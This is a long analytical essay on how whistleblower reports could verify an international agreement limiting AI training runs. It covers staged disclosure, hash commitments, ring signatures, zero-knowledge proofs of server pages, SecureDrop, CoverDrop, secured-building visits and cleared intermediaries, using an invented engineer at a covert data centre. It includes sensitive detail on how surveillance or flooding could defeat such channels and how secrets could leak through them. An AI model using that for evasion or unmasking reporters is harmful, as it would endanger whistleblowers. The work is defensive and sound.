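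A better answer to the objection is that the report only has to justify a slightly more intrusive next step, not prove the violation. The result of that step can then justify another, a process called staged disclosure. As an invented example, suppose the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that any given site is cheating, and that a report like the engineer's is 20 times as likely to arrive about a cheating site as about an honest one. The report raises the odds of cheating from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17%. That is far too low for an accusation but high enough to justify checking the power records. If the pattern in those records is ten times as likely under training as under inference, the odds rise to 200:99, or about 67%, and the case for an inspection is strong.

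The multiplication assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent, but they partly overlap because the engineer based her conclusion on the same power pattern. If she mistook an unusual inference job for training, the records would contain the same misleading pattern, and the true probability would be lower than 67%. The network records and customer traffic would be a better test.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar series of escalating steps for ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely. If that failed, it could ask the party to let automated tests output more than a yes or no. The two sides could also authorise more people to read the secret declarations, beginning with the party's own most relevant employees. In the final step, the verifier's staff would read the code, which would end its confidentiality.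 In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the party switch off chips during the investigation.

For a tip about a covert training run, the lowest step on the ladder, a request for clarification, is the dangerous one because it warns the violator. ICIG could risk such a warning when it sent the White House's lawyers a notice to preserve all records of the call, because it understood that officials had already taken steps to preserve them. In the invented case, the company still has the logs, so the first steps should use information that the verifier already holds, or look like routine checks.

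The engineer can also disclose in stages. Along with the form, she could write a second, sealed document that lists the logs that would prove the training and where the company keeps them. It would help an inspector a great deal and a rival much less, because it contains no copy of the logs. A cleared reader would open it only if the first checks supported the tip. She could instead keep it until the verifier asked for it, but every further contact increases the risk that her employer will notice, and by then she may have lost her access or her job. Submitting both at once is safer if she trusts whoever holds the sealed document. A list of logs is useless if the company deletes them, so she may also want to make a cryptographic commitment to their contents, which doesn't require handing them over.

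## Proving a claim without handing over the documents

An anonymous report is easy to fake, and the training logs that would back it up describe the company's methods. A screenshot of a single page would reveal less, but *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) points out that screenshots are easy to forge and that even a genuine one can show too much. For example, someone who proves that she is over 18 with a screenshot of her record also reveals her exact date of birth.

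Cryptographers have several ways to prove one fact about a document without showing the rest. Each proves something narrower than "this company broke the agreement", so a verifier has to know exactly which fact was proved.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, the file's hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unpredictable file from its hash.

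A company can therefore use a hash to commit to a statement without showing it. Suppose that in March it writes a declaration, *m*, about data centre 14.

1. The company picks a random number, *r*, of 256 bits.
2. It computes *c* = H(*m*, *r*), the hash of the declaration and the random number together, and gives *c* to the verifier.
3. To open the commitment later, it reveals *m* and *r*. The verifier computes the hash again, and if the result is *c*, this is the declaration from March.

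The random number *r* is there because declarations are easy to guess. Without it, if *m* could only be "training" or "inference", the verifier could hash both words and see which one matched. With *r* included, the verifier would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ numbers for each word.

One hash can also cover many records, using a structure called a Merkle tree. A company that logs its chip use every hour has 2,160 records after 90 days. It hashes each record with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and sends that hash to the verifier. The company can later open one hour by revealing that record, its random number and at most 12 other hashes (384 bytes), while the other records stay secret.

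The engineer can make her own commitment. On 10 April she could hash a finished log, such as the previous day's, together with a random number, and send the hash with her report. If the inspectors later obtain a log that matches the hash, they know that it existed on 10 April and nobody has edited it since. A mismatch is weaker evidence, because she might have hashed a file she made up. If the company deletes the log, the inspectors cannot recover it from the hash.

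An agreement could deal with the deletion of logs by requiring the company to send the verifier a hash of them every day. The company could not then change a log unnoticed after sending its hash, and failing to produce a log would itself be a breach. But the company could still write a false log and send its hash on time.

### The supervised computer

The verifier holds a commitment that it can't read, but an employee may know whether the declaration behind it is true. Baker and colleagues suggest an arrangement that lets employees read declarations and uses a hash to connect each declaration to the verifier's commitment.

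The company loads material that fits on a personal computer, such as training code and figures on how it divides computing power among projects. Model weights would usually need a larger machine. Representatives of both sides watch the employee read but can't see her monitor or keyboard. The company's representative makes sure nobody uses the computer for anything else. The verifier may take away only a hash.

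The verifier can be confident that the employee has looked at the declaration and that her employer didn't see her screen, which makes her harder to intimidate. The company knows that the verifier hasn't read its code. The hash guards against a company that keeps two versions of the declaration, an honest one for its staff to read and a false one for the verifier's tests. If the hash from this computer differs from the hash of the declaration used elsewhere, the company has to explain why.

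At data centre 14, the engineer would read the claim that the site only runs inference for customers. She could then tell the verifier that the claim is false, which conveys one bit of information. She shouldn't do this in front of the company's representative, so she needs to speak to the verifier privately. Her colleagues need private conversations too, so that hers doesn't stand out.

The computer is a weak point. Software from the company could show the employee one file and hash another, so the verifier has to inspect or supply the program that displays and hashes the file. But a program supplied by the verifier could leak pieces of the company's code disguised as a hash. The company can prevent this by computing the hash itself beforehand and letting only that hash leave the room.

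Reading declarations also spreads secrets inside the company, since the engineer might learn what other teams are doing. Baker and colleagues mention an alternative in which the engineer supplies information that should match the declaration. For example, she could enter the number of chips her team used in March, and a program could compare it with the declared figure without showing her anything.

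### Ring signatures

A verifier who receives an anonymous report can't tell whether its author has ever been inside data centre 14. An ordinary digital signature would settle this, but it would also identify her. She would sign with a key that only she holds, and anyone with the matching public key could check the signature.

Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), solved this problem with what they called a ring signature. They imagine a cabinet minister who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. A ring signature lists the public keys of all the cabinet members and proves that one of the members signed, without revealing which. The minister can use his colleagues' keys without their consent or knowledge.

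The scheme relies on the fact that each public key defines a function that anyone can compute forwards but only the key's owner can reverse. Call member *i*'s function *gᵢ*. To sign a report with a ring of *r* people, the engineer takes these steps:

1. She hashes the report to obtain an encryption key, *k*, and picks a random starting value, *v*.
2. For each colleague, she picks a random number *xᵢ* and computes *yᵢ* = *gᵢ*(*xᵢ*).
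3. She finds the one value of *y* for her own position that satisfies

E(*yᵣ* ⊕ E(*yᵣ₋₁* ⊕ … E(*y₁* ⊕ *v*) …)) = *v*,

where E means encryption with *k* and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The calculation starts from *v* and has to return to *v*, which makes it a ring.

4. She uses her secret key to reverse her own function and find the *x* that gives this *y*.

The signature consists of the public keys, *v* and all the *x* values. The verifier checks it by computing every function forwards and seeing whether the equation holds. Someone with none of the secret keys couldn't have closed the ring. The finished signature doesn't show where the ring closed, because every solution is equally likely whoever signed, so the company couldn't identify her from the signature even with unlimited computing power.

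From the signature alone, the company has at most a 1/*r* chance of guessing the signer in a ring of *r* people, which is 0.5% for a ring of 200 and 25% for a ring of four. But Richter and Kusner (2026) warn in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* that when few employees had access to the relevant information, an audit can reveal who probably reported it. The contents of a report can also narrow the list of suspects. If only six of the 200 people could see the power readings for all four halls, the engineer is one of six suspects.

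She could list all 5,000 employees of the company instead, but that would not make it harder to work out who saw the readings. It would also weaken her evidence, because the verifier would learn only that the author worked at the company, perhaps in sales. The best ring contains everyone who could know what the report describes, and if that is six people, the signature protects her very little.

Every member of the ring also needs a public key. Software engineers often have one for logging in to servers, but electricians and guards may not. If the company issues the key pairs and keeps copies of the private keys, it can sign false tips in its employees' names and flood the verifier with them. An agreement could avoid both problems by letting staff register keys directly with the verifier.

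Five ring signatures do not necessarily mean five witnesses, since one person could have made them all. Later designs, called linkable ring signatures, show when the same key signs twice.

An insider could also steal trade secrets by encrypting them and putting them in a ring signature in place of her colleagues' random numbers, and nobody without the key could tell. With 2,048-bit keys, each number *x* in the signature takes up about 276 bytes in the original scheme, so a ring of 200 needs about 55 kilobytes of them to sign a report of 580 bytes. An agreement that caps the size of reports should therefore have an intermediary check the signature and forward only the result.

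Rivest and colleagues describe two variations that would be useful here. In one, a signer generates her colleagues' numbers from a secret seed, which she can publish later to prove that she was the author, perhaps to claim a reward. Until then, she stays anonymous only if nobody has enough computing power to find the seed and nobody finds it among her possessions.

The other is a ring with only two members, the sender and the recipient. The recipient knows he didn't sign the message, so the sender must have. He can't prove this to anyone else, because he could have made the signature himself. The engineer could similarly add the verifier's key to a ring of her colleagues. If the report leaked, the company would have no proof that any employee had written it. But the verifier couldn't use the signature to convince other governments either.

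### Redactable records

A ring signature shows that the author belongs to a group, but she could still be lying or mistaken. For better evidence, the verifier needs part of the company's records.

Proving what one part of a record says without revealing the rest is easy if the company signs its records in a redactable form. The company hashes each field with a separate random number and signs the list of hashes. Anyone with the record can then reveal one field and its random number, give only the hashes of the others, and the company's signature remains valid. A design called TLS-N applies this idea to web pages. The server signs what it sends, and the user can redact parts before passing it on.

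These designs need the company's cooperation, and few companies would volunteer to sign evidence against themselves. An agreement could require every system that schedules work on AI chips to sign its records automatically. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes TLS-N as hard to adopt across the web because every website would have to upgrade.

A single field can also mislead. "Chip-hours: 19,200,000" might describe actual use or a forecast that nobody carried out. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier redaction schemes for not proving that a quoted piece appears in the expected context.

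### Proving what a server sent

Browsers and web servers protect their connections with a protocol called TLS. At the start of a connection, the server proves its identity, and the two sides agree on secret keys that both use to encrypt and authenticate everything that follows. This assures the engineer that a page came from her company's server, but she can't prove it to anyone else, because she holds the keys and could have authenticated a fake page herself.

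Zhang and colleagues' system, DECO, solves this problem by having the verifier hold part of the key until the page has arrived, and it requires no changes to the server. Suppose the engineer gains access to an internal dashboard that shows data centre 14's usage by type of job. If 20,000 chips have trained a model for 40 days, it shows 19.2 million chip-hours of training. She wants to prove that this figure is above one million. On the earlier assumptions, a million chip-hours perform 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows.

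1. The engineer's computer and the verifier's set up the connection to the dashboard together. The server sees one ordinary user and holds the whole authentication key, while the two computers hold one share each.
2. She requests the page. The two computers jointly authenticate her request without showing the verifier her password or giving her the whole key.
3. The server returns the encrypted page, and she passes it to the verifier. This commits her to the page at a time when she couldn't have forged it. The verifier then sends her its share of the key, so that she can check the page.
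4. Her computer produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data. The statement is that the page has a row for training at data centre 14 between 1 March and 10 April, with more than a million chip-hours.

| Field on the dashboard | Entry | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Site and period | Data centre 14, 1 March to 10 April | That they match the report |
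| Type of job | Training | That the row is about training |
| Chip-hours | 19,200,000 | More than 1,000,000 |
| Project name | Hidden | Nothing |
| Job settings | Hidden | Nothing |
| User logged in | The engineer's name | Nothing |

The verifier also learns which server sent the page and roughly how long it was. Zhang and colleagues built a similar proof that let online shoppers show, without revealing their names and addresses, that a shop had quoted them more than a certain price.

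The answer is a single bit, but repeated questions would reveal more. A verifier that tried seven thresholds in turn could narrow the total to about 1% of the original range. The parties should therefore fix the threshold in advance. Zhang and colleagues expect reputable services acting as verifiers to publish lists of the statements they will check and the websites they cover. Under an AI agreement, such a list could include statements about chip-hours and exclude any about code.

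The engineer can't use this method on a page she saved last week, because the verifier has to take part while the connection is open. The verifier also has to recognise the server. Public websites have certificates from authorities that browsers trust, but companies often issue their own for internal servers, and the engineer could issue a fake one on her laptop. An agreement would have to make companies register their genuine certificates with the verifier.

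The proof may also fail to convince anyone except the verifier. The engineer and the verifier together hold the whole key, so they could collude to forge a page. A government accused by a rival's inspectors would point this out. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a version in which a semi-trusted notary takes the verifier's place during the connection and signs a commitment to the session, which the engineer can show to others. Everyone then has to trust the notary. Zhang and colleagues suggest using several independent verifiers and requiring a majority to agree, which in this case could mean notaries from different states. But the engineer would have to repeat the procedure with each notary and risk discovery each time.

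### True statements about false records

A zero-knowledge proof can establish almost any statement about data that somebody has committed to, signed or sent from a known server, but it can't show that the data are accurate. For example, it can show that a number exceeds a limit, that hourly figures add up to a declared total, or that two sealed records agree.

The minerals trade has the same problem. *OreProof* (2026) presents a proof-of-concept system that lets gold suppliers prove claims about origin without disclosing the underlying data. Against the kind of attacker its designers tested, the system hid all four categories of confidential information, while an ordinary design exposed three. But a supplier who enters a false origin for a gold bar can still produce a valid proof about that entry.

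Zhang and colleagues assume that the server is honest, but in a covert training run, the server belongs to the suspected company. This matters less when the page incriminates the company, because companies rarely fake evidence against themselves. The verifier would still have to consider whether the page came from a test system with made-up data, or whether a hostile employee had edited the dashboard.

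A company that expects such proofs could label the training as inference. The row would then match the declaration, and the engineer could not use it to prove a violation. She would need a record that is harder to disguise. If the dashboard also counts customers' requests, she could prove that chip-hours are above one limit and requests below another.

A valid proof could make her report much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, the report alone raised the probability of cheating from 1% to 17%. If a report with a dashboard proof were 500 times as likely to be filed when a site is cheating as when it is honest, the probability would be about 83%. The 500 is a guess, but it is reasonable to give the report more weight when it comes with a proof, because a liar would have to tamper with a company system instead of just filling in a form.

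### Costs and readiness

In 2019, DECO needed 13 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes of memory to prove that a share price had reached a target. The verifier could check the proof in a hundredth of a second. More recent measurements come from TLSNotary, an open-source project with the same aim. It has a joint mode, in which the two computers share the keys as in DECO, and a proxy mode, in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic to the server. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives these times for a one-kilobyte request and a two-kilobyte response:

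| Connection | Joint mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

These tests ran on a powerful desktop computer and didn't include a threshold proof, which would take longer. The calculation would still take only seconds or perhaps minutes, which is negligible in a 90-day training run.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than speed. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) explains that in proxy mode the server sees the verifier's internet address. An internal dashboard would probably refuse the connection, and the attempt would warn the company. In joint mode, the server sees only the engineer's computer and can't detect the verifier. But her employer may also monitor its network and notice the upload, which is about 30 megabytes before the connection starts. That is over 50,000 times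 the size of her written report and takes most of a minute on a slow connection of 5 megabits per second.

The software is also immature. EthSystems' *zk-TLS* lists TLSNotary as an early (alpha) version that supports only TLS 1.2 and is not meant for production. PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, planned a production-ready release for the second half of 2026 but had paused work on the newer TLS 1.3, according to its roadmap, *TLSNotary*. The tool would therefore not work with a dashboard that accepts only TLS 1.3. According to TLSNotary (2025), the project's first design stopped working when the web moved to TLS 1.2.

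*πCreds* (2026) reports that several other systems of this kind are already in production. Some replace joint cryptography with trusted hardware, in which a protected part of a processor fetches the page and certifies the result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes this as the only practical option at present for large computations on private data, such as adding up millions of log entries. But Zhang and colleagues warn that breaking into one such device could expose the whole session, including the user's password. Rival states would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

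| Tool | Readiness in 2026 | Cooperation needed from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | In everyday use | Yes for its declarations; a reporter can commit to a file alone |
| Supervised computer | A proposal that needs only ordinary equipment | Yes |
| Ring signatures | In use, for example in the cryptocurrency Monero | None if staff already have keys |
| Redactable signatures | In use for digital identity documents | Yes, it has to sign its records |
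| Proofs of what a server sent | In production for websites; untested for AI whistleblowing | Little, but the verifier needs the certificates of internal servers |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Practical for small records | None beyond what the underlying record needs |

If an agreement came soon, hash commitments and supervised computers would be the best place to start. Both need the company's cooperation, but the company and the verifier handle the cryptography, and an employee only has to read a declaration and answer a question. Server proofs need much less cooperation from the company, but they require a frightened employee to run unusual software on a network that her employer controls.

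## Submission channels that withstand surveillance

The engineer in the invented case has a 580-character report and perhaps a hash to send with it. How she can send them depends on who is watching her.

A whistleblower's employer can probably see anything she does at work. Scher notes that companies and classified government offices already widely use software that logs what employees do on their devices or stops data from leaving. She can avoid most of this by using her own phone or computer, away from the office network.

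A state can follow a whistleblower home, record internet traffic throughout the country, and seize her phone. If it is more determined, it can film her in her living room, put spyware on her computer, and block or alter her messages. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat well-resourced states as the main threat to such agreements, so a channel that only withstands surveillance by an employer would fail against the violators that matter most. They still expect whistleblower programmes to be effective, but this depends on reports getting out.

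### SecureDrop

Newspapers have faced this problem for years. Many use SecureDrop, an open-source system that the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit organisation, maintains. In its usual set-up, a submission goes through these steps:

1. The source installs Tor Browser, which sends traffic through several volunteers' computers so that no single one knows both who is connecting and to what. She uses it to open the newspaper's submission page.
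2. The page gives her a random codename of several words. She types a message or uploads files.
3. The newspaper's server encrypts what she sent with the newsroom's public key.
4. A journalist downloads the encrypted files and carries them to a computer that never connects to the internet. Only that computer holds the key that opens them.
5. The journalist leaves a reply on the server, and the source reads it when she returns with her codename.

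Someone who later breaks into the server finds only encrypted files, and malware hidden in a submission can't spread from the offline computer. GlobaLeaks, another open-source system, also works through a web page and lets its operator write a questionnaire for people submitting reports.

The weak point is the first step, connecting to Tor. When there are few suspects, that is often enough to single out a whistleblower, according to *CoverDrop*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. Tor hides which page the engineer visits, but her internet provider can usually see that she is using Tor. If only two of the 200 people at data centre 14 used it in the week before the verifier asked for the centre's power records, the company's friends in government have two suspects. Tor has ways to disguise the connection, but she would have to know about them and set them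 up correctly.

SecureDrop can also be slow. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports that journalists at the Guardian, a British newspaper, can't open its SecureDrop themselves because the system is too complex. A small team of technically skilled staff passes messages between journalists and sources, which delays every reply.

### Hiding in the traffic of a news app

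Hugenroth and his co-authors, who work at the Guardian and the University of Cambridge, built CoverDrop to solve both problems. Their idea is to make every reader of a news app look like a possible source. The Guardian first deployed it in April 2025, and the University of Cambridge announced the public launch, under the name Secure Messaging, on 9 June. If a verifier ran the same system, the engineer's report would travel like this:

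1. She opens a section of the app, memorises a passphrase that the app generates, and writes her message.
2. The app compresses the text and pads it to exactly 512 bytes. More than 800 characters of ordinary writing usually fit, so her report needs only one message.
3. The app encrypts the message with the recipient's public key, then again with the key of the CoverNode, a computer on the newspaper's own premises.
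4. Whenever any reader leaves the app, it waits for a random time, typically about ten minutes, and sends two messages. For almost everyone, both are dummies. The engineer's message takes the place of one dummy.
5. The CoverNode removes the outer encryption, throws away the dummies and collects the real messages. Once enough traffic has arrived, it shuffles them and publishes a batch called a dead drop. It adds new dummies so that every batch has the same size.
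6. The recipient's software downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt each message. Only those meant for that recipient open.

Every reader's app downloads recent batches of replies at most once a day, and the engineer's app checks them for any addressed to her when she enters her passphrase. A question and its answer could therefore take a couple of days, and the app warns users that a response may take longer or never come.

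Someone who recorded all the traffic would see the engineer's phone behave like every other reader's. Seizing the phone would not help much either. Every copy of the app contains an encrypted vault of the same size. Hackaday's *Secure Communication Buried in a News App* (2026) explains that the app modifies this vault regularly, whether or not anyone is sending messages. If the police demand her passphrase and she enters a wrong one, they see the same error they would see on a phone whose owner had never used the messaging feature.

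The app uses a three-word passphrase on phones with a secure chip and a five-word passphrase on phones without one. The chip makes each guess take about a second, so Hugenroth and colleagues calculate that trying every three-word combination would take roughly 14,000 years.

### What the reviews found

7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* describes an audit of CoverDrop in January and February 2024. Six auditors with access to the source code found seven vulnerabilities, all of medium severity, and made 26 recommendations for hardening the system.

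Two of the vulnerabilities would have mattered to the engineer. An attacker who controlled her network connection could send the app to a false address, leaving her message "pending" forever. The Android test app didn't ask for the passphrase again after its user switched away from it, so anyone who picked up her unlocked phone could have read her messages hours later. The developers fixed both during the audit.

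The audit did not cover everything a real user would rely on. The auditors tested reference apps but not the Guardian's own apps, and the journalists' software was unfinished. The audit also took place more than a year before the 2025 deployment, so it doesn't cover later changes.

Hugenroth and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses that come from the design. CoverDrop offers little protection on a phone infected with spyware such as Pegasus, which can record the screen. Someone who secretly copied the phone's storage twice might see from the changes that its owner was using the feature. An attacker could also flood the CoverNode with bogus messages, so a violator of an AI agreement could bury a true tip under thousands of false ones. The newspaper can limit how many messages it accepts from each internet address, but then it generally has to refuse connections through Tor.

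Users also have to trust whoever runs the CoverNode, because its keys can reveal who sent a real message. A newspaper's sources have already decided to trust the newspaper, but the engineer might have to trust inspectors from a rival state. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that a future version could pass messages through several nodes run by different news organisations. An agreement could use nodes run by different states, so those states would all have to collude to identify her.

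The harder problem for a verifier is attracting enough ordinary users to hide its sources among. The Guardian has millions of readers, but few people would install a treaty inspectorate's app out of interest. The verifier could ask a popular news app to carry its channel, which would work until the state blocked the app. CoverDrop uses the same servers as the news to make it awkward to block one without the other, but that would not deter a state that already censors the newspaper.

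### When the room or the computer is compromised

Baker and colleagues judge Tor, VPNs and ordinary encryption insufficient against a state that seriously wants to silence its AI workers. A VPN carries a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another company's server. These tools protect a message as it travels between two computers, but a camera behind an engineer's chair or spyware that records her keystrokes can capture it before it is sent.

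An infected computer can also alter what she sends. It could change "data centre 14" to "data centre 41" while her screen still showed the correct number. The inspectors would ask for the records of the wrong site, find nothing and perhaps dismiss her as a crank. If she asked for confirmation, the same computer could forge a reassuring reply.

Blocking a channel is easier still, and the verifier may never know, because no reports arrive whether the state has cut the channel off or nobody has needed it.

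### Routine visits to a secured building

Baker and colleagues therefore propose avoiding the reporter's devices. The verifier would secure a building, perhaps an office near the company's, and the agreement would require the company to send relevant employees there from time to time. Each would speak to the verifier in private.

The engineer would then not need to do anything unusual. She would go because it was her turn, along with colleagues who had nothing to report. Every visit has to last the same time, or the employer could identify someone who stayed 40 minutes when everyone else left after five. The verifier also has to keep strict confidentiality inside the building.

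The plan needs the inspected state's cooperation, but Baker and colleagues think that states may accept formal whistleblower programmes as legitimate, which they would not do for spying. The arrangement also makes obstruction visible, because the verifier knows at once if the company stops sending people.

Visits to data centre 14 would take little working time. If each of its 200 employees spent half an hour in the building every month and another half hour travelling there and back, the company would lose 200 working hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. Baker and colleagues point out that the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud company AWS each have around 100,000 employees. On the same assumptions, each company would lose the work of more than 600 people.

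They would reduce the cost by inviting mainly the most relevant employees, accepting that some witnesses would never be invited. They think Tor or another anonymous internet channel may be good enough for people who know of a violation but are not closely watched. Such a channel would suit the power engineer who connected the unmarked warehouse better than it would suit a senior researcher on a secret project.

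Some relevant groups are small enough that almost every member could be invited. A violator who wanted to defeat the checks built into chips would probably need hardware security researchers. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200.

With monthly visits, an employee who decides to report on a random day waits about 15 days on average for a turn. In that time, the hypothetical training run would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft agreement's limit. Weekly visits would cut the average wait to three or four days but cost four times as much. Letting employees request extra appointments would be faster, but anyone who requested one would stand out.

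A dishonest company could choose the visitors, leaving the engineer off the list or sending a loyal colleague who claimed to do her job. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could look up visitors' publications and social media accounts, test whether they know what their role requires, and compare the number of people in each role with the industry norm. They add that any member of a doctored group could expose the deception.

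That last reply is the weakest, because a company that sends impostors will pick people it trusts. The other checks are stronger, though they work better for researchers with a public record than for technicians without one. None of them covers the staff of a hidden site, whom the state would never mention.

Coaching is harder to counter than impersonation because a coached visitor really does the job. Baker and colleagues would use the supervised computer to look for inconsistencies, but concede that every accomplice might be willing to lie. Coaching is also risky for the company. If it tells 200 people to insist that data centre 14 only serves customers, it warns them all that something may be wrong there, including some who had noticed nothing.

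The state could also question people after their visits or make them carry hidden recorders. The agreement could forbid the questioning, and the verifier could have visitors leave all devices at the door. But the verifier can't know what happens after they go home.

### The European AI Office's tool

No AI treaty has a channel like these, but the European Union has a working one for its own AI law. The European AI Office opened a whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

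According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to the providers that the AI Office supervises can report harmful practices or breaches of the Act. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. They can report anonymously in any EU language and attach supporting documents. A secure inbox lets them follow their report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

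*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls the channel the first official one of its kind in the world. AIWI, a support organisation that commented on drafts of the channel's policies, welcomed the commitment to obtain a whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties, but cautioned that it could not verify such protections in practice. The Commission's page gives no figures on reports received or their outcomes, so there is no public evidence yet that AI workers trust the channel.

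The tool would be a poor fit for the hypothetical 90-day training run because it could be too slow. According to Pingen, the office must confirm receipt within seven working days, decide whether it is responsible within fourteen, and normally give feedback on follow-up within three months. Officials may act faster, but if they used all the time allowed, they would take almost three weeks to decide whether the case was theirs, and the run would end before the engineer heard the result.

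She would also be submitting through a device. Encryption and anonymity would help protect her from an employer if she used her own computer, but they don't protect her from spyware or a camera. Relying on them is reasonable for an office that regulates companies in a union of states under the rule of law, but it would be inadequate for a treaty whose most likely violators are governments.

The EU's whistleblower tool also does little to keep technical secrets out of reports. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) describes it as accepting information in any relevant format, so an engineer might attach a whole folder of training code. The AI Office can receive such material because it is a regulator bound by confidentiality, but a treaty verifier with staff from competing states needs a channel that rejects it.

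### Limits built into the channel

A form is the simplest way to limit what a report discloses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, the separate route for named complaints requires the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of it. Forms can protect secrets and also help recipients. Staff who handle anonymous tips told Hugenroth and colleagues that first messages often contain too little to act on, such as "I know about a major corruption story". CoverDrop therefore prompts new users for context and shows them examples of good messages.

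A verifier could go further and replace most of the typing with menus. Suppose the form offers these choices:

| Entry | Choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One of 1,000 declared sites | 10 |
| Period | First and last week, within the past year | 11 |
| Scale | One of eight ranges for the number of chips | 3 |
| Violation | One of eight types | 3 |
| How the reporter knows | One of eight answers | 3 |
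| Records to check | Any combination of eight kinds | 8 |

The total is 38 bits, or less than five bytes, compared with 580 bytes for the engineer's written report. A form for hidden sites would need a location field instead of a menu of declared sites, and 28 bits are enough to identify any square kilometre of land on Earth.

A determined thief could still use the menus as a code. Sending the 79-character sentence that describes mixture of experts would take 17 such reports. The verifier would therefore have to limit how many reports each person can send, which is hard if it doesn't know who they are. Linkable ring signatures would show that one key had signed 17 times. Another method is blinded tokens, which a server can validate without being able to link them to the people it gave them to. Hugenroth and colleagues are looking into these for CoverDrop.

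Refusing attachments stops the largest leaks. CoverDrop carries no files, partly to prevent abuse, and its small messages would protect a developer's secrets as a side effect. But a 50-kilobyte training script, compressed to a quarter of its size, would fit into 25 messages. An insider could send it in a day or two if two messages went out each time she left the app.

These limits make the evidence worse. The proof from the company's dashboard would make the engineer's report much more convincing, but it needs an upload far too large for CoverDrop. Even a ring signature for 200 people would take 108 messages. A 32-byte hash fits easily, but a field for it also gives a thief room for 32 bytes of encrypted secrets that nobody could tell from a real hash. Menus would also prevent the engineer from explaining that the power use of all four halls rises and falls in step, unless someone had thought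 to include that option.

A separate route for protected material recovers some of the loss. Guardian journalists, for example, make first contact by text and then guide the source to SecureDrop or the post if they need documents. A verifier could stage disclosure the same way, receiving the form on one channel and any later documents on another that leads only to cleared staff or a trusted cluster.

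The encryption can enforce that separation. Hugenroth and colleagues mention that a news organisation could split its most important key into shares and store them in different places. An agreement could split the key for protected documents between the verifier and a neutral body, so inspectors from a rival state could not open a file on their own.

Visits need limits as well, because a visitor can disclose a lot in a private conversation. At 150 words a minute, someone who talks for 20 minutes says 3,000 words, about 30 times the length of the engineer's report. The verifier could have every visitor fill in the same form in the room and speak only if a follow-up question from the agreed list required it. The company could reasonably search visitors for storage devices before they left its site, so the engineer would have to memorize the location of the logs.

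The right-hand column of this table assumes that the operator adds no further limits:

| Channel | Surveillance it resists | Capacity | Speed | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office tool | An employer's, from a private device | Text and documents | Receipt confirmed within 7 working days; feedback normally within 3 months | Confidential handling, but no narrow limit on content |
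| SecureDrop | A state that watches the network, though it may notice the use of Tor | Large files | Hours to days, depending on staff | Encryption, but accepts any file |
| CoverDrop | A state that records all traffic and seizes the phone once | 512 bytes a message | Usually minutes until the app sends; a day or more for a reply | Too small for weights; short methods fit |
| Routine visits | A state that films homes, infects computers and blocks messages | A conversation | About two weeks' wait on average if monthly | Depends on the agreed questions and on searches |

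A verifier that can run only one channel should choose the visits if it mainly distrusts declared sites, because they are the only option that works even if the state watches its engineers at home. There are too many builders and suppliers to invite, and most are watched less closely, so they need something like CoverDrop with a form. The closely guarded staff of a hidden site have no safe channel and may have to leave the country before they can report anything.

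## Cleared intermediaries between the reporter and the verifier

If the engineer reports directly to a verifier that employs people from rival states, any secret she leaves in her report may reach a rival. A cleared intermediary reads the report first and forwards only what the verifier needs. The engineer can then write more freely, because she no longer has to decide alone which details are harmless. But one more office learns the secrets, and perhaps her name, and that office can choose not to act on the report.

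### From raw report to filtered finding

Suppose that on 10 April the engineer sends an intermediary the six-entry form and the sealed list of logs. She adds an explanation she heard from a colleague: the power in all four halls dips together every 40 seconds, because a new training method lets the chips exchange results less often. The intermediary would take these steps:

1. It records the time, moves the report to a computer that never connects to the internet, and gives the engineer a receipt.
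2. It authenticates her. It can check a ring signature or a proof from the dashboard, or meet her and confirm her name and job. It must not ask her employer.
3. It separates the fact of the violation from protected detail. Here it would keep the statement that the power use of all four halls rises and falls in step, and remove the rest of the explanation.
4. It assesses plausibility, for example by checking that the site has the 14 megawatts of power that 20,000 chips need.
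5. It forwards the form to the verifier, with a grade for credibility and a note of how much it removed.
6. It stores the original until the verifier reaches a finding, then destroys it.

Separation takes the most skill. A lawyer would probably cut the words about a new method but might leave in the 40 seconds, which seem harmless. An expert could infer from that figure how often the chips exchange results, which is part of the secret. So at least one reader has to understand how developers train models. If the intermediary can contact the engineer safely, it should also show her the filtered version, because she would notice if an edit had changed "most of the chips" to "all of the chips".

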